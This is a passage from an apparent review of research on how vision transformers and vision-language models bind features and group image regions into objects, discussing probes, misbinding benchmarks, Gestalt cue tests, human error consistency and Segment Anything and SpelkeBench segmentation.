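| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Full shuffling lowered the score for individuals by about a fifth and the score for kinds by about a ninth, as expected if the signal mainly separates individuals. But the shuffling must also disturb anything else that the probe's weights pick up, such as position. Shuffling an equally large part of the embeddings that is unrelated to objects would show how much of the drop is specific to the signal.

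In the opposite experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the binding part of every patch with the average of that part across the patch's true object. The score for individuals rose by less than two points, to 37.0 per cent, while the score for kinds fell slightly, to 43.6. The gain is rather small given that the edit used the annotators' outlines, which supplied part of the answer.

They also compared the probe's scores with the attention weights in the following layer. In middle layers the correlations were 0.16 and 0.20, so attention follows the same-object relation only loosely. (Other work finds attention heads that follow contours.)

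Li and colleagues acknowledge that splitting an embedding neatly into a "feature" part and a "binding" part is a simplification. They say they tested only segmentation and haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. They also say it is unclear how different training tasks produce binding. Their work covers only which patches go together, not other forms of binding.

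### Binding as a quantity of information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, study one of those other forms, which features go together. They describe a scene by two lists. *F* records which features are present, such as red, blue, circle and square. *O* records which objects are present, where an object is a combination of features, such as a red circle. If *Z* is a network's representation of the scene, the binding information in *Z* is

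*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*).

*H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about which objects are present before looking at *Z*, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, so *N* equally likely possibilities give log₂ *N* bits of uncertainty.

A network could reduce this uncertainty just by registering features, since a scene without red has no red circle. Huang and colleagues therefore also define a version that counts only what *Z* adds once the features are known:

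*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*).

The subtraction works because a complete list of the objects also settles which features are present.

Two colours and two shapes make the smallest interesting case. Four objects are possible: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Suppose that both colours and both shapes are present and that any number of the four objects may appear. Then seven sets of objects fit:

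- all four objects (one set);
- any three of them (four sets);
- the red circle with the blue square, or the red square with the blue circle (two sets).

If the seven sets are equally likely, someone who knows only the features still lacks log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information. If at most two objects can appear, only the last two sets remain, and 1 bit is enough to tell a red circle with a blue square from a blue circle with a red square.

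Huang and colleagues measured binding information in DINOv2-Large using images of 18 coloured shapes, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes and placed without overlap. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 concerned the features. They trained probes to predict whether each possible object was present, then estimated the remaining uncertainty from the probes' error.

| Source and probe | Binding information | Share of total | Beyond features | Share of total beyond features |
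|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| All patches, attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

A linear probe recovers almost nothing from the summary token about how features combine, so the token seems to hold only a list of them. The quadratic probe recovers far more, which fits Li and colleagues' result for pairs of patches. Huang and colleagues conclude that the token contains less than half of the binding information. The 48.5 per cent figure is strictly a lower bound, because an imperfect probe can only overstate the remaining uncertainty. They argue that the true figure is close to it, since the deep network recovered little more than the much smaller quadratic probe.

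The shapes didn't overlap, which makes the 92.2 per cent for the full set of patches less surprising. A patch on a red square will mostly have contained red and parts of a square, and nothing from other objects, so the attention probe had to find the right patch and check its contents. The test also leaves out the case of the identical mugs, because *O* records only whether there is a red circle, and adding a second one doesn't change *O*. The definitions allow position to count as a feature, but this experiment didn't use it. A network could therefore score 100 per cent here and still merge two objects of the same colour and shape.

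When objects hide one another, less binding information is available. Huang and colleagues rendered scenes of simple solids from five camera heights and probed the summary token together with the average of the patches. From the highest camera, where the objects overlapped least, the representation held 58.7 per cent of the binding information beyond features. This share fell steadily to 45.0 per cent at the lowest camera.

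Singal found no such decline in photographs. The visible patches of partly hidden objects even seemed to go together better than those of fully visible ones, but the difference nearly vanished when he compared objects of the same size. Singal asked whether an object's visible patches go together, while Huang and colleagues asked which combinations of features a scene contains. In their most crowded views, one cube almost entirely covers another, so some of the missing information may never have reached the network.

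### Features attached to the wrong object

Vision-language models pass patch embeddings from a vision network to a language model, which answers questions about the image. They sometimes make mistakes that resemble illusory conjunctions. In one example that Huang and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, a model asked to describe one cell in a grid of patterns reported "a triangle with an X inside", combining shapes from two neighbouring cells. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) also counts reversed roles among such errors, as when a model describes a man in trousers as "the pants are wearing the man".

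In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent measurement of how often models confuse objects of the same kind. They collected 524 images with rows of three to six things of one kind, such as cars, cups or people, and left out images with unclear colours or heavy overlap. They then asked 9,580 questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" and counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it was true of another member of the row. Of the seven models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest misbinding rate, at 5.8 per cent of all questions, followed by Qwen3-VL-Plus at 9.3 per cent. Five open models, some of them several years old, ranged from 13.7 to 34.0 per cent. The study did not test the strongest models of late 2026, whose error rates may differ.

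Some of the errors may not be failures of binding. A model that misreads a silver car as white is counted as misbinding if another car in the row is white. Xu and colleagues repeated some of the questions with images cropped closely around the target. For LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model, misbinding fell from 34.3 to 15.2 per cent, so the neighbouring objects had evidently caused many of its errors. For Gemini, it rose from 7.2 to 9.0 per cent. Crops can include parts of a neighbour, but this result suggests that many of Gemini's errors come from misreading colours or from trouble with cropped images.

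About 80 per cent of the misplaced answers came from an object next to the target, which Xu and colleagues interpret as competition between neighbours. But picking one of the other objects at random would select a neighbour two times in three in a row of three, and roughly 60 per cent of the time across their mix of row lengths. The effect of neighbours is probably real, but smaller than it appears without accounting for chance.

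Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, traced how seven open vision-language models tell objects apart. They showed a model an image of several objects, described all but one, and had it describe the remaining object. Some attention heads first found the positions of the objects already described, others then selected the position of the remaining object, and a last group used that position to look up its colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the internal codes for "left" and "right", the models gave the colour of the other object in more than 79 per cent of cases. The models therefore use position to tag individual objects, as do the attention heads that Sabri and colleagues studied.

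These position codes were less accurate, and the models made more errors, when the objects in a scene shared more features. Haputhanthri and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen2.5-VL. When it searched for a green T, for example, it also attended to other green letters and to Ts of other colours. The model uses the same representations of colour and shape for different objects, which lets it handle new combinations but also lets similar objects interfere with one another.

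These vision-language models may thus struggle partly because they fail to retrieve information that the patches already hold. Huang and colleagues found nearly complete binding information in DINOv2's patches, but note that a model may be unable to use everything a probe can recover. Their result doesn't apply directly to these models, which use other vision networks. Retraining can, however, change how a model retrieves visual information. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the coordinates, colour and shape of each object in turn before answering, which resembles the way people attend to objects one by one. After training on images with up to ten objects, this version could still count 11 to 15, while a version trained to answer at once fell to 0 per cent accuracy. Both versions struggled with real photographs, although the one that gave coordinates did better with larger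 numbers.

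## Whether models group by the cues that people use

Two systems can draw the same boundary around a mug using different cues. One may follow the mug's smooth outline, while the other follows the change of texture at its edge. Their boundaries would match on most photographs but differ for a mug with the same texture as the table. Researchers therefore test models on one Gestalt cue at a time and check whether models and people make mistakes on the same images.

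*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how high accuracy can mislead. A convolutional network, ResNet-50, was trained to judge whether an image of scattered lines contained a closed shape. It was right 99.95 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for people. People did just as well when the lines were white instead of black, but changing the colour or thickness of the lines brought the network close to chance. Another network, which could use only squares of 33 by 33 pixels, still scored close to 90 per cent. It could detect open shapes from a loose end on a short line, without following the line all the way round. ResNet-50 apparently relied on something else, since it still did well when short lines surrounded the shapes and made loose ends useless as a clue.

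Early studies of Gestalt cues in neural networks disagreed. Nicholas Baker and colleagues (2018) concluded that convolutional networks don't perceive illusory contours, while Been Kim and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained on natural scenes do show closure. Valerio Biscione and Jeffrey Bowers (2023) described the evidence as mixed. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) cites Biscione and Bowers as support for continuity in neural networks but as mixed evidence for proximity.

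### Continuity

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether vision transformers use continuity to tell two identical objects apart. They generated images of two copies of a random blob, 5 to 12 pixels apart, and trained the quadratic same-object probe on pairs of patches from these images. The copies match in colour, texture and shape, so those properties don't help distinguish them, and the narrow gap makes proximity less useful.

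They then tested the probe on scrambled versions of the images. In one version, they rotated each patch of a blob in place, which keeps the patch's content and position but breaks the blob's outline. In the other, they shuffled each blob's patches among the positions the blob occupied. They repeated the experiment with thin open curves. The table shows the probe's accuracy at each model's best layer, using whichever scrambled version gave the higher score. Always choosing the more common answer would be right 50.1 per cent of the time.

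| Model (Base size) | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| Supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Supervised, 32-pixel patches | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
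| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Scrambling lowered accuracy for every model, by 6 to 17 percentage points, so an unbroken outline helps. But the probe kept most of its lead over the baseline without one. On MAE's embeddings, for example, it beat the baseline by 48.9 points with intact blobs and lost only about a quarter of that lead with scrambled ones. Proximity probably explains much of the remaining lead. The probe had learned from intact blobs, so unfamiliarity with scrambled ones may also account for some of the drop.

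Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for the attention heads responsible. They shifted one patch of a blob's outline out of alignment, a few pixels at a time, and measured how much attention the neighbouring patches directed to it. They divided this by the attention the patch received when rotated, so a high ratio means that a head directs more attention to the patch when it completes the curve. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, had high ratios that peaked when the patch lined up exactly. Heads with high ratios for blobs also tended to have them for curves and for objects in ImageNet photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66. Untrained networks had no such heads beyond the first layer, so training must produce the ones in later layers.

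To test whether these heads contribute to binding, Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring ones with their average values. In every model, this impaired the probe more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones for at least one layer. As a control, they disabled 20 random sets of heads from the same layers, and found that the continuity heads were typically more selective for at least one layer per model. This criterion is easy to meet by chance, because if the layers were independent, a random set of heads would land in the top quarter for at least one of 12 layers about 97 per cent of the time. Tartaglini and Lepori call the result positive but preliminary.

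In these images, a head only has to match edges where two patches meet. People can also join pieces of an outline across gaps, which psychologists call contour integration. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this with fragmented outlines of everyday objects. The fragments were either short line segments that followed the outline or round dots with no direction. Fifty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 12 categories. They identified half of the objects with only 35 per cent of the fragments present.

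Most models recognized the colour photographs and complete outlines about as well as people did, but did much worse on the fragmented images. People's accuracy with the full set of fragments, estimated from fitted curves, was about 83 per cent. Models without further training reached about 15 per cent, where chance is 8. Training a linear classifier on each model's vectors with 120 fragmented images raised the models' accuracy to about 44 per cent. Among the 1,038 models tested with such a classifier, the size of a model's original training set predicted accuracy well (a correlation of 0.81), while architecture made little difference. Only models trained on about five billion images came near human performance. GPT-4o, a vision-language model that was a generation old by 2026, did almost as well as people without extra training.

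Both people and models did better with segments than with dots, which suggests that direction helps them join the pieces. This advantage was larger in models trained on more images (a correlation of 0.59) and in models that did better overall. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks learn contour integration from data and don't need special wiring for it. The correlations alone support this less than they seem to, because models trained on more images also tend to be larger. In addition, a model near chance on both kinds of fragment can't show much of an advantage for either, so the advantage would rise with overall accuracy to some extent regardless.

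In a training experiment in the same paper, small networks trained on both fragmented and ordinary images acquired the preference for segments. They also relied on shape over texture more than a network trained specifically to do so, though they became slightly worse at recognizing colour photographs. The kind of training image may therefore matter as much as the number of images. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that photographs on the internet contain too few partly hidden objects, because photographers prefer a clear view.

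### Closure and symmetry

Closure makes people see a complete shape where the outline has gaps. In a figure by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, three black discs, each with a wedge missing, seem to lie under the corners of a triangle. People see the triangle's sides even between the discs, where nothing marks them.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, gave such figures to MAE. They took the vectors from certain attention heads, reduced each to the three numbers that varied most, and displayed these as colours. The triangle stood out from its surroundings when the discs lined up, but not when they faced the wrong way. In other images, dots along a curve had nearly the same colour as the blank spaces between them, and squares close together shared a colour. These pictures suggest that MAE groups by some of the cues people use, but the researchers selected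 the heads and figures, and the pictures don't show that anything later in the network depends on the triangle.

*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, used MAE's own output instead. The researchers hid part of a figure, as in MAE's training, and looked at what the network drew there. To test symmetry, they arranged dots in mirror-image pairs, hid one dot, and moved its partner up or down by 6 or 12 pixels. The dot that MAE drew moved with the partner, although nothing near the hidden patch had changed. The drawn dot became fainter when they removed the partner or disturbed the other dots, so MAE wasn't simply copying one dot across the image.

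The evidence on closure is less clear. Rotating distant segments of an outline changed how MAE filled a gap, but adding up to 12 more gaps elsewhere in the outline had no consistent effect. Li, Lin and colleagues point out that the second test doesn't separate the effect of closure from that of other changes in the outline.

They then asked where the completions come from. They further trained two copies of one trained MAE, one on 100,000 natural images and the other on "texforms" of the same images. A texform keeps some of an image's texture and coarse form but scrambles its global form, so a photograph of an animal becomes an unrecognizable patch of fur-like texture. Both copies then completed 20 versions of a Kanizsa square, with sides that were straight or bent inward or outward.

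The researchers scored each completion by F1, which combines two shares. Precision, *P*, is the share of the edges drawn that lie within two pixels of the expected boundary. Recall, *R*, is the share of the expected boundary that has a drawn edge within two pixels. The score is

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

A completion that recovers 80 per cent of the boundary, but with only 40 per cent of its edges in the right place, scores 0.53. The copy trained on natural images averaged 0.516, and the copy trained on texforms averaged 0.263. The texform copy also drew edges less than a third as strong, so it may have lost some of its ability to draw any sharp edges, rather than its ability to represent the square.

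A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. Li, Lin and colleagues hid one arm of a cross. Continuing the nearby edges (the local completion) gives a straight side, while matching the opposite side (the global completion) gives a fourth arm. They also hid one lobe of a lobed circle, which can be completed locally with a smooth arc or globally with another lobe. The table shows the average squared error between MAE's drawing and each completion, so a lower number means a closer match.

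| Figure | Model | Error from local completion | Error from global completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original MAE | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| Cross | Further training on natural images | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Cross | Further training on texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 |
| Lobed circle | Original MAE | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Lobed circle | Further training on natural images | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Lobed circle | Further training on texforms | 0.022 | 0.122 |

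After training on texforms, MAE drew the straight side of the cross almost perfectly, so it could still draw a boundary, but it now followed the nearby edges instead of the whole figure. MAE's preference for global form therefore depends on training images in which distant parts fit together, as the parts of a body or a mug do. Because the experiment began with a network that already had this preference, it shows what sustains the preference but not how it arises. The experiment also included only one trained copy of each kind of model, so the spread in the results reflects variation between figures, not between training runs.

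No single component seems responsible for these completions. Li, Lin and colleagues disabled each of the 128 attention heads in the part of MAE that rebuilds hidden patches. None of the 16 heads that mattered most for continuing a contour were among the 16 that mattered most for placing the sides of the Kanizsa square. Psychologists group both effects under perceptual organization, but this MAE apparently produces them in different ways.

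### Figure and ground

When a convex (bulging) region meets a concave (hollow) one, people tend to see the convex region as the figure. Li, Wen and colleagues reported the same tendency in MAE. They first found a direction in its vectors that separated annotated objects from backgrounds in 1,495 photographs. In drawings with a convex and a concave region, the convex one usually fell on the "object" side of that direction. Adding a border reversed the assignment in one of their examples and left it unchanged in two others. They say this pattern matches human tendencies.

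Arnold and Gröbner looked for the source of this preference in BEiT, a vision transformer that also learns by filling in hidden patches. BEiT chooses each missing patch from a fixed set of visual codes instead of predicting its pixels, which let Arnold and Gröbner measure how strongly each part of the network contributed to choosing one code over another. They drew 10,000 black darts (triangles with a notch in one side) and hid the notch, which BEiT could fill with white to keep the dart or with black to make a full triangle.

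BEiT reliably rated the triangle as more likely than the notch. The two fillings were about equally likely through most of the network's layers, and the difference became clear only at the last. One attention head in the first layer made the triangle slightly more likely, while another in a later layer made the notch more likely. Reducing the first head's output to 30 per cent of normal made BEiT restore the notch.

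This is good evidence that the head affects the completion, but weaker evidence that BEiT organizes figure and ground as people do. People prefer to see one side of a visible border as the figure, whereas BEiT had to predict the content of a hidden area. It may have closed the notch because of a general tendency to fill gaps with the surrounding colour. Arnold and Gröbner tested no people on the darts, so we don't know how often a person would draw the triangle.

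### Sensitivity to global arrangement

Closure, symmetry and figure-ground organization all depend on how distant parts of an image are arranged. Li, Wen and colleagues tested whether a model's vectors encode that arrangement. Each trial has an original photograph and two distorted versions that keep its local textures but randomize their positions. The model's choice is the image whose final vector differs most, on average, from the other two. Thirty-two people saw the same sets of three images for 800 milliseconds and picked the one that looked most different.

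Most models trained on category labels did worse than people, while MAE and CLIP generally did better. DINOv2 did significantly worse than MAE and CLIP. Further training on category labels lowered scores whatever the original training had been, but it didn't erase the information needed for grouping. One convolutional network trained as a masked autoencoder, and then on labels, scored 69.8. Keeping only the most active fifth of its units raised its score to 94.6 without retraining.

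A model can score higher than people on this test without grouping the way they do. The two distorted images come from the same artificial process, and a model can pick out the photograph by any trace that this process leaves. People had less than a second to look and weren't told what to look for. The test therefore shows that some models keep information that grouping requires, but not whether they use it for grouping.

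### Errors on the same images

None of these tests of single cues shows whether models and people find the same images difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It starts with *c*ₒ, the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong. Two accurate observers will often both be right by chance, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, that is

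*c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ).

Suppose that a person names ten silhouettes and gets the first two wrong. The table shows κ between this person and five invented models.

| Model | Silhouettes it gets wrong | Accuracy | Agreement with the person | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 80% | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 80% | 8 of 10 | 0.38 |
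| C | 3 and 4 | 80% | 6 of 10 | −0.25 |
| D | 1 | 90% | 9 of 10 | 0.62 |
| E | None | 100% | 8 of 10 | 0.00 |

For model B, *c*ₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is 0.12/0.32. Models A, B and C are equally accurate, but only A makes the same mistakes as the person. Model E scores zero because it makes no mistakes to compare. Shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy, but a high κ doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always return the same list.

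In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that different convolutional networks made much the same errors. The networks' errors matched people's only about as often as expected by chance for line drawings and for images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. People agreed with one another well beyond chance.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) applied the measure to 45 newer models, using 80 filled black silhouettes from 16 categories. Ten people had named the same silhouettes in an earlier study, with an average accuracy of 71.9 per cent. The average κ between pairs of these people, 0.489, is the human benchmark. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those reached the benchmark: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro.

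| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| *People* | *71.9%* | *0.489* |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| DINOv2 | 80.0% | 0.441 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Supervised transformer | 76.2% | 0.218 |
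| MAE | 38.8% | 0.188 |
| BEiT | 36.2% | 0.172 |

Newer models weren't consistently closer to people. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 0.329 and 0.389, well below version 4.6's 0.589. The study doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026, and these uneven results make it hard to guess how they would score.

Accuracy constrains κ somewhat, as model E shows, but Athreya and Malladi's claim that it leaves κ free to vary is close enough here. Even at 85 per cent, the highest accuracy in the study, a model could reach a κ of about 0.62 with a person of average accuracy, so being too accurate doesn't explain why 30 of the 34 models fell short.

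The counts are rough. With only 80 images, just 13 models have a 95 per cent interval for accuracy entirely above the human average, and small changes in κ would alter which models reach 0.489. The benchmark also averages over people who differ widely, with κ between pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi compared models with the combined answers of all ten people, which might be easier to match than one person's. To check this, they compared each person with the other nine and got almost the same average, 0.487.

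Naming silhouettes mainly shows whether a model can recognize things by shape alone, and whether the same shapes are difficult for models and people. The task has been classified as a test of closure, but a filled silhouette has a complete outline and no gap to close.

Athreya and Malladi's other tasks concern similarity. In one, a model sees three coloured marks and picks the odd one out, and in another it does the same with three photographs of objects. Among models that only produce vectors, DINOv2 agreed with people most often about colours (70 per cent) and CLIP about objects (50 per cent). A model that always chose the same position would score 35 per cent on colours and 39 per cent on objects. Correlations between model rankings on the study's four tasks ranged from only 0.15 to 0.62, so a model's agreement with people on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another. These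 tasks also do not test which parts of a scene a model groups together, and judging which colours are alike is only a first step towards that.

### The conflicting results for masked autoencoders

MAE came last in the same-object probe and fourth of nine in the two-dot task, but it did as well as any model on the test with identical blobs. The tests differ in their images, the part of the network they examine and how they extract an answer.

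| Test | Images | What the researchers examined | Result for MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-object probe | Photographs | Patch embeddings, best layer | 76.3%, against a baseline of 72.6% |
| Two-dot task | Photographs | Patch embeddings, last layer | 80.7%, against a baseline of 50% |
| Identical blobs | Generated shapes | Patch embeddings, best layer | 99.0%, against a baseline of 50.1% |
| Global arrangement | Photographs and distorted versions | Final vector for the image | Better than people |
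| Silhouettes | Filled outlines | Vector for the image, matched to categories | 38.8%, 44th of 45 models |
| Kanizsa squares and crosses | Drawings | Rebuilt pixels | Partial recovery of boundaries; global form preferred in crosses |

The two tests conflict more than their raw scores suggest, because their baselines differ. In the two-dot task, the readout from MAE's embeddings avoided 61 per cent of the errors that guessing would produce, compared with 44 per cent for the best supervised transformer. In the same-object probe, MAE avoided only 14 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the supervised transformer. The supervised models did about equally well in both tests, so whatever differs between the tests affects MAE in particular.

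The choice of layer explains part of MAE's lead over supervised models in the two-dot task. Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer, whereas the same-object probe worked best on the supervised transformer about two-fifths of the way through its layers. Li, Wen and colleagues found that supervised transformers also registered global arrangement well in early and middle layers and then gradually lost it, while MAE kept it almost to the end. A test of the last layer therefore favours MAE. But the choice of layer can't explain MAE's poor result in the same-object probe, because Li, Salehi and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best result.

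The images could plausibly explain that result. Two objects in a photograph usually differ in kind, so a network that represents kinds well has an advantage in the same-object probe. MAE's 38.8 per cent on silhouettes suggests that it represents kinds poorly, at least in a form that a simple readout can use. Kinds don't help to separate two identical blobs, so a network has to use position and the course of the outline, which it also needs for filling in hidden patches. The explanation fits the test by Khalil Sabri and colleagues, which compared only objects of the same kind and in which MAE's best attention head did as well as DINOv3's. It's still a conjecture, and it doesn't explain the results on the two-dot task, because most of those photographs presumably also show objects of different kinds.

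The difference between readouts may account for the rest. The two-dot readout can combine two embeddings in more complicated ways than the quadratic probe, so MAE may hold the relevant information in a form that only the two-dot readout can use. Image size could matter too. Li, Salehi and colleagues matched all models to DINOv2's grid of 1,369 patches, but MAE normally trains on images of 196 patches, and an unfamiliar grid might disrupt a network that depends heavily on position. Neither explanation has direct support yet.

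MAE also has a built-in advantage with Gestalt figures. Completing a cross takes both its main network and the smaller network that rebuilds hidden patches, but probes examine only the main network. When Li, Lin and colleagues combined the main network trained on natural images with the rebuilding network trained on texforms, the preference for a fourth arm reversed. It also reversed in the opposite combination. The mismatch between the two networks could have caused these reversals, so they don't show where the knowledge of global form lies. They do suggest that probing only the main network could miss some of what the whole system can do.

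Training both readouts on the same MAE, at its normal image size and at every layer, would distinguish between most of these explanations. Half of the "different" pairs in the photographs would need to come from two objects of the same kind, and half from two objects of different kinds. If object kind explains MAE's weakness, MAE should fall behind DINOv2 only when the two objects are of different kinds.

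## Objects as annotators outline them and objects as things that move together

Few of the models in these experiments learned from outlines of objects. Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM) did, and they return the outline of an object at the point where a user clicks on a photograph. Such outlines record what annotators count as an object, which may not move as a separate unit when pushed. For example, an annotator can outline the logo printed on a mug, but the logo can't move separately from the mug.

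### How the Segment Anything models learned their outlines

For *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) needed far more outlines than people could draw, so they had annotators and the model take turns. At first, professional annotators clicked on objects, and an early version of the model (SAM), trained on public collections of outlines, turned the clicks into masks, the sets of pixels that make up each segment. The annotators corrected these masks, producing 4.3 million. The model then filled in the masks it predicted with high confidence, and annotators added 5.9 million for objects it had missed. Finally, the model worked alone. The researchers prompted it at a 32 by 32 grid of points on each of 11 million photographs and kept the masks that were stable and predicted with high confidence, 1.1 billion in all.

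The released SAM learned only from these automatic masks, so people drew almost none of its training outlines directly. But the model that produced the masks had learned from human annotators. SAM's image network began as a masked autoencoder, so the features that did poorly in the same-object probe can support good outlines after further training.

Annotators checked the automatic masks by correcting every mask in 500 images. For 94 per cent of the masks, the original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90 per cent, whereas earlier studies estimated the overlap between two annotators at 85 to 91 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the model matches human annotators, because an annotator who starts from an existing mask may accept a boundary that they would have drawn elsewhere.

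A click is often ambiguous, because a point on a shirt can indicate the shirt or the person wearing it. A model that gave one answer would learn to average the two outlines, and the result would fit neither. SAM instead returns three masks, usually a whole, a part and a subpart, with an estimate of how accurate each one is. During training, only the best of the three counts:

loss = min(ℓ(*m*₁, *t*), ℓ(*m*₂, *t*), ℓ(*m*₃, *t*)),

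where *t* is the target mask and ℓ measures how badly a mask fits it. Suppose that the target is a whole mug and the model returns the mug, its handle and a logo. Training then improves the first mask and leaves the other two alone. SAM can thus learn several levels of the tree of wholes and parts that Martin and colleagues described in people, without having to choose one.

### Whose conventions the models learn

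The researchers told the 130 annotators, who all worked in Kenya, to segment every object they could identify, starting with the most prominent. They suggested picking things the annotators could name or describe, and encouraged them to move on to the next image once a mask took more than 30 seconds. Annotators could follow these instructions and still differ. Mintun and colleagues give the example of a pair of boots, which one annotator may outline as a single mask and another as two. They don't believe the annotators' backgrounds made a meaningful difference, but they report no comparison with annotators elsewhere.

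Other conventions come from software. The researchers deleted specks and filled holes smaller than 100 pixels, and removed masks that covered 95 per cent or more of an image. In LVIS, a different collection, outlines can't contain holes, so the outline of a plate also covers the food in the middle.

A model can learn the habits behind a dataset's outlines. ViTDet, a detector trained on the outlines in COCO and LVIS, matched those outlines better than SAM did (51.0 against 46.5 on COCO, and 46.6 against 44.7 on LVIS). But when annotators rated masks for LVIS objects without comparing them with the official outlines, they rated SAM's higher. Mintun and colleagues suggest that ViTDet had learned the quirks of each dataset. If so, a supervised model agrees with human outlines partly because it has learned the conventions of a particular dataset.

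Later versions rely more on language. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) lets a user type a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and marks every match in an image or short video, giving each one its own identity, so an object is now a member of a named kind. Some of the training phrases came from an ontology of 22.4 million entries based on Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. AI models trained on people's decisions to accept or reject masks took over much of the checking.

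An object's name doesn't always determine its boundary. For example, Carion and colleagues ask whether "mirror" includes the frame. They had three experts annotate each test item and allowed for more than one valid answer.

The latest update, Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), mainly speeds up video processing by following up to 16 objects in one pass. Meta also describes a conflict in SAM 3's design that applies to the two mugs. To find every mug, the model needs features that are similar for all mugs, but to follow one, it needs features that distinguish that mug from the other. SAM 3 therefore uses one component to detect kinds of objects and another to track individual objects, and both use the same image network.

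### A benchmark of movable things

Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, built SpelkeBench, a test for the physical notion of an object, the Spelke object. They started from EntitySeg, a collection of photographs with detailed outlines. They removed the outlines of "stuff" such as sky and ground, then looked through the rest and removed things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They chose 500 varied images from what was left and drew their own outlines for another 50 from recordings of robots at work.

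The three collections would segment a labelled bottle on a shelf differently. SAM often has a separate mask for the label, as well as for shadows and parts such as a camera's lens. EntitySeg tends to outline the whole bottle, along with the wall and the fixed shelf. SpelkeBench outlines only the bottle. SAM and SpelkeBench differ by design, since under SAM's guidelines raters accept either a logo or the container under it as the right answer to a click on the logo.

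However, most of SpelkeBench's outlines come from EntitySeg's annotators, and the researchers judged by eye, without pushing anything, which of the outlined things could move. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with people's ideas about what would move. It also can't contain a physical unit that no annotator would outline as one thing, such as a plate together with the food on it.

### Segmenting by imagined pushes

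To find such segments without outlines, Venkatesh and colleagues trained SpelkeNet, a 7-billion-parameter network, on about 7,000 hours of internet video and several standard collections. It learned to predict optical flow, the distance and direction each point in an image moves between two frames. At test time it receives a still photograph.

1. The researchers tell the network that the camera is not moving. Otherwise a moving point might mean that the camera had turned, in which case the whole image would shift.
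2. They apply a "virtual poke", an arrow that specifies how one point moves.
3. The network fills in the motion of the rest of the image, one place at a time and in random order. Each prediction takes account of the earlier ones, so a forearm can follow the hand. Repeating this produces different outcomes.
4. The researchers repeat the process with pokes in other directions and measure how far each point's motion follows the poke.
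5. They apply a threshold, and the points above it form the segment.

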